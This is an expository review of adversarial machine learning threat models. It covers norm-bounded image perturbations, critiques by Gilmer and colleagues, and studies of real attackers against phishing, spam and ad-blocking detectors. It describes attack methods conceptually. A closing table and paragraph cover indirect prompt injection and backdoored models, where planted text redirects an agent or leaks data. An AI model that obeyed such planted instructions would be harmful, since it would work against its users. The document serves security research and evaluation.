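Even where the argument holds, it justifies using the test to reject models, but not to rank them. A classifier with 0% accuracy under small changes is also unsafe against an attacker with fewer restrictions. But if one classifier has 46% accuracy and another has 60%, the argument gives no reason to expect the second to do better under larger or different kinds of changes.

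catherio made a more modest claim, calling small-change examples a "proof of concept". They prove that a classifier can make obvious mistakes, so any system that is safe only if its classifier never makes them is unsafe. This argument needs just one example and no assumptions about what attackers prefer, but it also gives little reason to keep measuring accuracy within a norm ball once somebody has found the example.

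### Attacks and proofs that a computer can find

The L∞ limit makes an attacker's calculation unusually easy. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer faced a version of the knapsack problem because each word he changed reduced his profit. Under L∞, each pixel can change by up to ε, regardless of how much the others change. The fast gradient sign method can therefore find the worst change against a linear model in a single step. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it to logistic regression, a linear model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with ε at 0.25.

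Mądry and colleagues ran tests from many starting points, and the results suggested that the search for the worst change is tractable even though deep networks aren't linear. Earlier researchers had expected it to be intractable. Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker, who can use only gradients, with the one in modern cryptography, who can solve only problems that take a reasonable amount of computation. They considered the limit to gradients fair because researchers train almost all deep networks with gradients too.

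A distance limit also allows proofs that no attack exists. Szegedy and colleagues had outlined the idea in 2013. If layer k of a network can enlarge a change by at most a factor L_k, then

‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K · ‖r‖

where φ(x) is the output for image x, r is the change and K is the number of layers. If this bound is smaller than the shift needed to overturn the winning class, no change of that size can alter the label.

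"Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates limits on how much each of eight AlexNet layers can amplify a change to its input, with factors between 2.75 and 11. Their product is about 790,000, so the bound allows an input change of length 0.01 to shift the output by nearly 8,000. This is much too loose to guarantee robustness, but the paper notes that a large bound doesn't mean a harmful change exists. Later researchers produced usable proofs, but Goodfellow noted that each proof applies only to a particular norm ball.

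The calculation is easier for attackers than for defenders, because one successful change proves that a model is vulnerable, while a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that measuring robustness exactly within a norm ball is NP-hard in general. On handwritten digits, however, Mądry and colleagues' defence had withstood many attempts to break it within its L∞ limit by mid-2018, which supports their claim that gradients find nearly the worst change there.

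Tractability is a good reason to use some mathematical measure of size, but not to weight every change equally. Lowd and Meek's linear cost function is a weighted norm when the features are continuous and the weights are positive, and it works with both gradient attacks and proofs. Researchers could therefore have kept different weights for different features without losing much convenience.

### One number for every paper

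In the spam literature, each team tested filters against its own model of the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues gave their spammer a utility of 20 for each delivered message, while Lowd and Meek counted the words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Because the measures differed, the results didn't show which filter was safer.

A shared limit lets researchers compare defences on the same images. Mądry and colleagues mentioned a quantitative measure of robustness as one advantage of their formula. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, traced the usual measure, the error rate on an altered test set, to the 2014 paper. He noted that it isn't a true worst case because the starting images are picked at random. RobustBench, a public leaderboard launched in 2020, uses the same idea to rank image classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. For the small photographs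 of CIFAR-10, its L∞ limit is 8 of 255 brightness levels, the same as in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

A precise limit also makes it possible to prove a claim wrong. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* treats this as essential to scientific research, whether or not the motive is security. Athalye and colleagues gave an example of such a claim: 90% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against an attacker who knows the whole network and can make changes with an L₂ size below 5. Anyone who brings the accuracy down to 80% within those rules has refuted the claim. An attacker who uses larger changes may have discovered something important but hasn't refuted it.

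Common rules encouraged research. Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty recent papers that used them, and took this as evidence that measurable rules make follow-up work easier. But the reported results were often wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All had been tested against attackers with full knowledge, and none was backed by a proof. They reduced the accuracy of six to about 0% and partly broke a seventh. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that had turned out to be weaker than first reported.

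A model's measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on its robustness, because a better attack could lower it. Two defences are comparable only if researchers have attacked both equally hard. Otherwise, a defence that disrupts the standard attack's search for adversarial examples can look better than one that is more robust. Gilmer and colleagues described a warning sign they called hardness inversion, in which a model appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. This is suspicious because an attacker who knows the network's parameters, for example, can ignore them, so he should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

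The norm limit probably lasted mainly because it made results comparable, but this is an inference from how many papers used it. Comparability also isn't a reason to prefer norms in particular. If researchers had been able to agree on penalties for changing words, a benchmark using them would have made spam filters comparable too.

### Two explanations from circumstance

Two other explanations are interpretations, and the authors of the papers that adopted the limit did not offer either of them.

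One reason given is that image datasets offered little basis for any other attacker model, because they have no malicious class and no one who gains from a misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, illustrated their method with pictures that AlexNet mislabelled as ostriches, an error that benefits no one. The 2013 experiments by Biggio and colleagues fit this explanation, since only the malicious PDFs needed a rule to protect their contents.

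Goodfellow recalled that before about 2013, adversarial examples did not interest most researchers, because their models made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs. Once networks matched people on some image benchmarks, the remaining failures became puzzling. Some of the motives in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* also require no attacker who stands to gain. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, while a deliberate search may find one quickly. Another is to measure how far machines still differ from people.

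But the kind of data can't be the whole explanation. Gilmer and colleagues found at least two papers on malware detectors in which the attacker could change only a limited number of features. Malware detection has a malicious class, and malware writers have something to gain, so the malware researchers could have modelled the attacker's aims and costs. By then, researchers were apparently applying the limit to other kinds of data out of habit.

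The other explanation is that the people who adopted the limit came from outside security research. Szegedy and colleagues cited 13 works, none of them about security. Goodfellow and colleagues cited no research on spam or intrusion detection, and Mądry and colleagues cited none of the studies from 2004 to 2013 on those subjects. Missing citations are only weak evidence that these researchers didn't know the earlier work, especially for Szegedy's 2013 paper, which was about how neural networks behave and to which spam had little relevance.

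Other researchers in the field clearly knew the older work. A year before Mądry and colleagues' paper, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) connected the two literatures in a survey, *SoK*. They based their threat model partly on the Berkeley taxonomy of 2006. They kept the term "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model, and still listed integrity and availability as attackers' goals. They cited Lowd and Meek, Wittel and Wu, and the ANTIDOTE study of poisoned network detectors, and placed the new attacks on image classifiers in the same framework. They also thanked Goodfellow for comments on an early version.

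Some researchers worked on both the older attacks and norm-bounded ones. David Wagner co-wrote the 2002 paper on mimicry attacks and the 2018 slides that called the norm-based definition incomplete. When he used that definition, he already knew that an attacker could disguise an intrusion by adding more than a hundred system calls. Unfamiliarity with security research may help explain the choices made in 2013 and 2014, but it doesn't explain why people who knew the older attacks kept using the norm bound.

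In his 2018 lecture, Goodfellow mentioned Dalvi and colleagues' paper and Globerson and Roweis's as earlier work on securing convex models, which he considered very different from securing neural networks. Convex models are easier to train because gradient steps can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. This difference is a good reason to develop new defences for neural networks, but it doesn't justify leaving out the attacker's costs, because a spammer who garbles his message loses the same sales whichever kind of model filters it.

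## The security case against the standard rules, and the replies

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues asked whether real attackers would keep to the limits that most defence papers placed on them. Under what they called the standard rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data and can change it only within a norm ball. They thought researchers who justify a set of rules by security should name at least one real system that the rules fit. They looked for such a system and found no compelling case in which the attacker needs an undetectable change.

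Subtlety often helps an attacker, since a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. But if no invisible change works, the attacker can make a visible one or start from a different input. In one example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. His viewers will put up with odd cropping or a wide border as long as they can watch the fight.

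Gilmer and colleagues proposed sorting attackers by what they can submit: a change to a given input that nobody can detect, any change that preserves the input's content, any input that doesn't look suspicious, any input that carries the attacker's payload, or any input at all.

They exempted some older security research from their criticism. For example, they did not fault a spam study for limiting the number of changed words, because the study gave a realistic reason for the limit.

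### Easier attacks in the usual examples

Defence papers rarely discussed real systems at length, but they often mentioned the same few examples. For each, Gilmer and colleagues found an easier way for the attacker to get what he wants:

| System | Attack on the classifier | Easier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Alter a stop sign so that the car misreads it | Put a bag over the sign or knock it down |
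| Malware detector | Change a few features of a given malicious program | Rewrite or encrypt the code in any way that keeps it working |
| Face recognition at a guarded door | Wear patterned glasses that fool the camera | Wear a realistic disguise that fools the guard too |
| Traffic camera | Alter a number plate so that the program misreads it | Use a spray that overexposes the photograph, or a retractable cover |
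| Cheque reader | Alter a cheque so that the machine reads a larger amount | Forge a cheque in the ordinary way |

Gilmer and colleagues doubted the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes but makes more mistakes on ordinary signs. They reasoned that an attacker can knock down a stop sign without knowing any machine learning, and that this works in any light and from any angle. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them down.

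In other examples, people check the machine's work. If a cheque reader records more than the amount written on the cheque, a bank teller who compares the two amounts will reverse the payment. If a driver causes the program to misread a plate, the only result is that a person will look at the photograph.

The malware example reintroduces the attacker's effort, which the norm limit left out, because an imperfect detector may still be useful if evading it takes a lot of effort. A system's owner can also add protection outside the classifier. For instance, a voice assistant can announce every command it receives, and a phone can check the depth of a face as well as its picture.

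Despite these examples, a subtle attack could still be useful in some cases. A road crew will soon put a fallen sign back up, while a sign that looks normal to people could mislead cars for months. But a limit on pixel changes doesn't account for how long the attack must last or who inspects the sign, and a defender has to consider both.

### Changing only the background

Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the distance limit. In their example, the attacker wants to harass someone by posting a compromising photograph of them. He has to get the picture past a filter and keep the victim recognisable, but he doesn't care whether people notice the edits.

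They used handwritten digits as a stand-in for such photographs and attacked Mądry and colleagues' defence, which was still unbroken within its own limit. Their attacker could change the background in any way but could not touch the digit. They counted a pixel as part of the digit if its value was above 0.7 or it was within two steps of such a pixel. The defended network's accuracy fell to 0%.

A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network or its training data, and it took a median of six attempts to cause a mistake.

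Raising the limit on pixel changes would not solve this problem. The altered images were so far from the originals under every norm that a ball large enough to include them would also include genuine images of other digits, so the copied label would often be wrong.

As Gilmer and colleagues acknowledged, the result is unsurprising because Mądry and colleagues had designed the defence only for small changes to each pixel. But a person can easily read a 3 with a line through it, so the network had not learned to ignore changes that people ignore.

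### The test set attack

An attacker can also leave the inputs unaltered. In the test set attack, he submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If it makes mistakes on a share e of ordinary inputs, the probability of at least one mistake in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

and he needs 1/e attempts on average. Any classifier with a test error above zero is therefore vulnerable, and a defence that increases its ordinary error rate makes the attack easier.

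Adversarial training often makes a network mislabel more unaltered images. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on photographs from 100 of ImageNet's classes. A normally trained network mislabelled 13.3% of unaltered photographs, while one trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 16 brightness levels mislabelled 25.5%. An attacker who submits unaltered photographs at random therefore needs 7.5 attempts on average to get one mislabelled by the ordinary network, and 3.9 by the defended one.

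Gilmer and colleagues cited 11 papers whose defences increased the error rate on ordinary inputs. *RobustBench* (2020), the paper on the leaderboard, later reported that every model with high L∞ robustness was still noticeably less accurate on unaltered images than normally trained models.

People were already using something like the test set attack for fun. Not Hotdog was a popular phone app that decided whether a photograph showed a hot dog. Gilmer and colleagues searched Twitter and found users who had fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. These users presumably had no special expertise and knew nothing about the model.

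A low error rate may not be enough against a stronger attacker who can search for errors. In separate work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and others showed that such an attacker reliably finds errors even in a model that fails on fewer than one input in 100 million. The networks they trained were already close to the greatest L₂ robustness possible at their error rates, so a defence could improve robustness substantially only by reducing ordinary errors. Nobody had shown that this relationship holds for photographs.

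The test set attack works best for an indiscriminate attacker who can try repeatedly. Someone who wants to post one particular photograph can't substitute another, and a website might ban him after his first attempt. Gilmer and colleagues recommended assuming that any increase in test error makes a system less secure. That assumption is too strong when attackers need specific inputs to get through, because the system might benefit from giving up some ordinary accuracy to better resist altered inputs.

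### Goodfellow's dissent

Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a classifier should be easier to attack if it makes mistakes in a larger volume of the space of possible inputs. Goodfellow disagreed in a short section of the paper, arguing that volume is usually irrelevant and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether the same inputs fool other models.

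His example was the fast gradient sign method. The altered images it produces take up no volume in the space of possible inputs, just as a line takes up no volume in a room. But an undefended network gets nearly all of these images wrong, and an attacker can calculate each one in a single step. A larger number of errors scattered unpredictably among the possible inputs could be less useful to the attacker.

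Goodfellow also argued that the usual test set seldom represents the conditions in which people will use a model. In most cases it is too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume that they always are. He recommended choosing a defence according to how often the owner expects attacks. If a defence lowers ordinary accuracy by c percentage points and raises accuracy under attack by g, it pays off when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

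c / (c + g)

He took an example from his work with Kannan and Kurakin, in which a defence called adversarial logit pairing was better than no defence if at least 7.1% of inputs were attacks. This implies that the defence gained about 13 points of accuracy under attack for each point it lost on ordinary inputs. Another defence in the comparison was more accurate than logit pairing on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any share of attacks.

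The 7.1% figure assumes that attackers stay within the norm ball and run only ten search steps. A better search would probably lower the defended model's accuracy and so raise the threshold. If attackers draw lines across images instead, the owner needs a new measurement. Goodfellow's method of weighing the errors is sound, but it requires an attacker model that fits the system.

He also defended small perturbations as a subject for basic research. If studying them shows how deep networks work or where they fail, the findings may later help with realistic security problems. Gilmer and colleagues largely agreed. They wanted researchers to keep removing the errors these perturbations cause, but to present the work as a contribution to machine learning unless they could describe a plausible threat.

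### Error plotted against attack strength

Biggio and Roli had made a different objection the year before. They accepted a limit on distance but called it a misconception that adversarial examples should be changed as little as possible. They argued that finding the smallest change that fools a network, as Szegedy and colleagues did, measures how sensitive the network is. A security test should instead look for the allowed change that makes the classifier most confident in the wrong answer, as Biggio and Roli's 2013 attack on PDF detectors did, and repeat the search with larger and larger limits.

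The average size of the smallest successful change can hide a weakness. Suppose classifier A fails on each of ten images once the change reaches size 5, while classifier B fails on five of them at size 1 and on the other five at size 9. The average is 5 for both. If changes are limited to size 2, A still gets all ten images right, but B gets only five. A security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against the limit, shows this difference.

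Biggio and Roli illustrated such curves with the vision system of iCub, a humanoid robot, which had to recognise 28 objects. They tested a defence that rejected images too unlike the training examples. It helped against small changes but caused some extra mistakes when nobody was attacking. With larger changes, a picture of laundry detergent could produce the same internal features as a picture of a cup, so the defence no longer rejected it, though people could still see the detergent. A test with only small changes would have made the defence look much better than it was.

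They also pointed out that Carlini and Wagner had defeated several defences by using high-confidence attacks where the original tests had used minimal ones.

This objection applies less to Mądry and colleagues' test, because their attacker already looks for the greatest loss within the limit. But a leaderboard that reports accuracy at a single value of ε gives only one point on the curve. Even the full curve doesn't address Gilmer and colleagues' objection, since a test that keeps enlarging one kind of change may never include the kind an attacker would use.

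### A contest without a distance limit

In September 2018, Brown, Carlini and other researchers at Google and OpenAI, including Goodfellow, proposed a contest with no limit on perturbation size. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, they asked defenders to build a classifier that tells birds from bicycles and never makes a confident mistake. Attackers could submit any picture that clearly showed a bird or a bicycle. They could photograph a bird, draw one by computer or edit an existing picture as heavily as they liked.

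Without a distance limit, a program could no longer copy the correct label from a nearby image, so people had to judge every attack. An attack counted only if all the judges agreed on what the image showed and the model confidently gave the wrong answer. The model could decline to answer when unsure, but to stop defenders from declining everything, Brown and colleagues required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images.

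Attackers would receive the complete model and its code, and each team could submit up to ten attacks a day. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that survived for 90 days, and the rest to people who broke defences.

Brown and Olsson (2018), in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, promised to launch the full contest once participants had conclusively beaten three fixed attacks in a warm-up. Two of the attacks made norm-bounded changes to images, one under L∞ and one under L₂, and the third rotated and shifted the images.

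The warm-up results already showed that resistance to one kind of change does not guarantee resistance to another. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists a small network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method that had 19.6% accuracy against the L∞ attack. An undefended version had 0%, and both had 0% when the attacker rotated and shifted the images. On the birds and bicycles, an undefended network had 92.2% accuracy under rotation and shifting but 1.6% under the L∞ attack.

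In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a model that scored 100% on every warm-up attack. The organisers wrote that they were checking the result and preparing to launch the full contest. Good First Issue's listing of the repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, shows that the code was last changed in September 2020, so the full contest apparently never began.

Qin and Uesato's result is good evidence that a model can resist three known attacks at once. It is weaker evidence that a model can resist new ones, since Brown and colleagues had expected many warm-up entries to fit the fixed attacks too closely. The full contest was meant to test whether a defence withstands attacks its designers didn't anticipate.

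Even the full contest would have differed from the older attacker model. Its attackers had no payload to deliver and lost nothing by changing a picture, and mistaking a bird for a bicycle counted the same as the reverse. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes a later competition that also allowed large, visible changes, but its goal was to find stronger attacks rather than a classifier that could withstand them.

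### Whether norm training helps against other changes

If resistance to small pixel changes is a first step towards security, training for it should also help against other kinds of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, using 32 attacks of five types. Three types limited the size of the pixel changes by a norm (L∞, L₂ or L₁), one altered the frequencies that the JPEG format stores, and one warped the image elastically. They trained networks against each type at several strengths, then tried all the attacks on every network.

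Training networks against strong bending improved their accuracy on strongly bent images but reduced it against every other type of attack. Networks trained with an L₂ limit did slightly worse against L∞ attacks than those trained with an L∞ limit, but better against all other attacks.

The same group's *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* measured transfer more systematically. Kang and colleagues chose six attacks for testing only: the L₁, JPEG and bending attacks, plus simulated fog, snow and a patterned noise. Each attack searches for the version of its effect that does the most damage, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. A network's score against attack A is

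score(A) = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training against A)

A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as networks trained for that very attack. The table shows results for selected networks, with L∞ limits in brightness levels out of 255:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against L∞ | Mean score against the six other attacks |
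|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L₂, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defences provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks. Their results also offer some support for the standard rules, because L∞ training with a limit of 4 tripled the mean score while reducing ordinary accuracy by less than three points. But increasing the limit from 4 to 32 raised the L∞ score by 16 points and lowered the mean score by more than 10. Anyone choosing a network by its L∞ score alone would have picked one that did worse against the other attacks and on unaltered images.

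Even the best mean score is only about half of what training against each attack achieves. That score may also overstate how well norm training transfers to other kinds of change, since the L₁ attack itself uses a norm and the JPEG attack applies an L∞ limit to the stored frequencies.

Attack strength matters here too. One network trained against L₂ changes seemed to resist slight bending well, but its accuracy collapsed when the bending increased. Testing only slight bending would have suggested that the network's resistance to L₂ changes carried over to bending.

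In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that some of these conflicts are unavoidable on a simple artificial task. Each input is a grid of features, one of which is a strong clue to the correct label while the rest are weak clues. A classifier that relies on the strong clue can withstand small changes to every feature, but an attacker can move that clue by shifting the grid. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction allows 49 possible positions. If the classifier relies on the weak clues, shifting does little harm, but small changes to all of them can reverse the answer. The proof doesn't establish that the same choice is unavoidable with photographs, and Qin and Uesato's entry shows that a network can sometimes do well against both kinds of attack.

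*Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models still resist mainly the attacks they were trained on. The paper promotes a rival type of defence, which tries to clean an image before classification. But it also reports that adversarially trained models coped better than earlier cleaning methods when attackers kept the same L∞ limit and changed only their search method.

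*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which models do best against the threat they trained on and significantly worse against others. An owner could train a separate model for each threat, but the amount of training would grow in proportion to the number of threats, and the owner would have to know which threat he was facing.

Some researchers have responded by testing more widely. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains models against L∞ changes and evaluates them under 23 conditions, including 12 attacks across three norms and image damage that cameras commonly produce. Others expect to keep updating the model. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) notes that defences still focus mainly on L∞ and L₂ limits, and studies how to adapt a trained model when a new kind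 of attack appears. Owners of spam filters had also relied on retraining to deal with new attacks.

A third group has replaced pixel changes with changes to meaningful features of a picture. *StyleAT* (2026) applies such attacks to seven face recognition models that had more than 99% accuracy on unaltered faces, and finds that accuracy drops as the attacker's budget increases. The models had no defences, so the experiment doesn't show whether norm training would have helped them. *StyleAT* also still measures the attacker's strength by the size of the change he can make, and doesn't account for the resources he needs to make it.

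## Which attacker model fits attacks on deployed systems

In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needs an undetectable change, but they argued mostly from hypothetical examples. Few researchers see what attackers send to working systems. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues had better access for *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), because their group included employees of Meta and the security company Norton. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. They then studied a phishing detector, Facebook's spam filter and an evasion contest in detail.

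### How phishers got past a working detector

A phishing page imitates a well-known website so that visitors will type in their passwords. A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its detector, which uses deep learning to recognise such pages by their appearance. When the detector is uncertain, human analysts examine the page. The researchers counted about 9,000 such cases in July 2022. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US standards institute NIST, gives the number as 4,600.

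Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 pages whose makers seemed to be evading the detector. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, for example to make a company's logo harder to recognise. The researchers noted that these tactics take little effort and are decades old, and found no sign that anyone had calculated gradients.

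Apruzzese and colleagues' sample, though, contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary, so it would miss any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. Biggio and colleagues designed their 2013 attack on PDF detectors to cause that kind of confident mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted that they couldn't prove attackers never use gradients. Their evidence is much stronger for the claim that phishers don't need them.

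A phishing page also has to fool the person who sees it. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this on 470 people. Half judged legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages, phishing pages the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and some of the 100 pages that had evaded the commercial detector. Each person saw 15 screenshots and knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than they would be at home.

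The researchers had altered pages in four ways: adding small images at the bottom, inserting typing errors, making the password visible in its box, or adding a background image. Only the typing errors made the pages easier to spot than ordinary phishing. Participants tended to overlook a new background, although it changes far more of the screen than typing errors do. A limit on pixel changes could therefore allow the typing errors and forbid the background, even though fewer people would fall for the page with typing errors.

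Participants also spotted the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Dalvi and colleagues' 2004 model can account for this drawback, because it includes lost sales in the spammer's cost of disguising a message. The comparison is imperfect, since the evasive pages dated from 2022 and imitated only eight brands, while the ordinary ones came from a 2018 dataset and imitated fifteen. The two sets of pages may also have differed in other ways.

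### Gradients as a substitute for trial and error

Researchers can reasonably defend gradient attacks as a quick way to estimate what a patient attacker without gradients could find by trial and error. This defense depends on the two searches being similar. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) assumes that they are, except that the attacker tries random changes where the researchers calculate promising ones. In the paper's tests, trying more candidates at each step helped only up to a point, because the gradient had already picked out the changes that mattered most.

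This reply justifies using gradients in tests, but not limiting the attacker by distance. Biggio and colleagues used gradients in an attack that only added keywords to a PDF, so a tester can keep the efficient gradient search and replace the norm ball with the limits the real attacker faces.

The case for gradient-based attacks is weaker for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an intruder can't see a deployed detector's gradients and that its owner doesn't let outsiders query it. The detector's features also depend on one another, which restricts the changes an intruder can make. The paper considers the most practical attack to be blind changes, which require no queries or knowledge of the model. It uses this argument to recommend against expensive defences, and it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the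 absence of real cases, so it adds little independent evidence about what intruders do.

### Queries, time and money

Facebook's spam filter has four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including repeated test messages. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few messages reach. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so a spammer may not know which action triggered it or whether a classifier was involved. Lowd and Meek's spammer, by contrast, got a clear answer to each of several thousand test messages.

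In the 2021 anti-phishing challenge of MLSEC, a machine learning security competition, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that time can matter more than queries. If a query costs one cent and an expert's time costs $50 an hour, the 288 queries that the winners saved are worth $2.88, or about three and a half minutes of work. Query counts matter more if the system's owner limits queries. Blocking each account after 400 queries would have stopped the faster team but not the slower one.

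Algorithms can need even fewer queries than these experts did. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes attacks that evade phishing detectors in about 30 queries while preserving the page's appearance and function. But the query count doesn't include the work of building the attack. Konstantin Berlin, who led AI work at the security company Sophos, argued that criminals spend less on calculating an adversarial example than on engineering a tool that can produce many different attacks without obvious features in common.

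Researchers rarely measure that expense. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning. Just three gave any cost in dollars, and those covered only expenses. None measured human labour. Attack papers usually counted queries, while defence papers measured how much the defence reduced performance.

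Apruzzese and colleagues wanted researchers to model attackers who give up when an attack costs too much, as Dalvi and colleagues had done. They also saw value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, who are more common in practice. Under the 2017 rules, such a defence counts as broken if an attacker who knows the whole network gets past it.

### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who worked with machine learning. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on the learning component:

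- Job applicants had stuffed their applications with material meant to please a selection program.
- Two people reported image recognition errors in self-driving cars, but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.
- Workers who felt threatened by automation had delayed or sabotaged the labelling of training data.
- One person said that somebody had retrained systems to give false outputs, without explaining how.

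The other descriptions were too vague to classify, were about data breaches, or involved ordinary security problems such as stolen computing power. Elsewhere in the survey, one person described users who tested different comments against a spam filter and told each other what got through. Lowd and Meek's spammer tested a filter in the same way, but used a program instead of doing it by hand.

These low numbers don't prove that attacks are rare. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models.

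In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners about what access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% worked on systems where outsiders could both examine the model and submit inputs, which the standard attacker with full knowledge must be able to do. Another 34.6% worked on systems where outsiders could submit inputs but not examine the model.

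The survey also compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need:

| Queries | Share of practitioners whose systems allow this number | Published evasion attacks that need this number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | not applicable |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
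| Unlimited | 15.6% | not applicable |
| No answer | 19.1% | not applicable |

Lowd and Meek's First-N attack took between 3,000 and 4,300 queries, so at most 24% of these systems would have allowed it. Later attacks that need fewer queries would still fail against more than half of the systems. But access is a poor measure of danger, because an outsider who can query a model may have no reason to attack it. The survey also left out people who worked only with services like ChatGPT, which are designed to accept inputs from strangers.

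### Advertisements that must look unchanged

Ad-blocking is the best case for a limit on how much an attacker can change an input. Traditional ad-blockers look for advertisements in a page's code, which a publisher can disguise without changing what readers see. A perceptual ad-blocker examines the displayed page instead, so the publisher has to change the picture to evade it.

In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr and colleagues (2018) misled seven ad detectors with success rates of 100% by altering advertisements, the small logos that identify them, and other page content. They also fooled a program that detects advertisements in radio broadcasts.

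The publisher resembles the norm-bounded attacker in several respects. He must start from a particular input, the advertisement his client paid for. The client won't want readers to see a damaged version, which rules out the blurring and cropping that phishers use. An ad-blocker usually runs in the reader's browser, so the publisher can install a copy, study it and test it as often as he likes.

A norm ball still only approximates what a publisher can do. Adding a plain border or moving the advertisement slightly might satisfy the client while exceeding an L∞ limit. Tramèr and colleagues carried out these attacks themselves, so they showed that publishers could use them but not that any were doing so. They expected the resulting arms race to favour the publishers.

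An attacker can also harm other users by posting an altered image on Facebook that causes the ad-blocker to remove another person's post. This is an availability attack on a trained classifier, which belongs in the table cell that Biggio and Roli left empty. A test that alters one image and checks only that image's label would miss the damage, because the removed post was not altered.

### Attacks sorted by goal

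NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by what the attacker wants to achieve. For classifiers and other predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues use the three violations that the Berkeley group had listed by 2011: availability, integrity and privacy. For generative systems, which produce text or images, they add a fourth, misuse:

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Example with a language model |
|---|---|---|
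| Availability | To stop other people from using the system reliably | Planted text makes an assistant refuse ordinary requests |
| Integrity | To make the system work against its purpose and for the attacker | Instructions in a web page redirect somebody's agent |
| Privacy | To obtain restricted information | An assistant reveals a confidential document it has read |
| Misuse | To get around the owner's restrictions on use | A user obtains output that the developer has forbidden |

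The taxonomy's index also lists supply-chain attacks, such as distributing a model with a hidden backdoor, although this category describes how an attack reaches its target more than what the attacker wants.

One technique can serve several goals. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a language model will read while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues list it under attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. Changing a few words of the planted text might turn an attack that disables an assistant into one that steals data.

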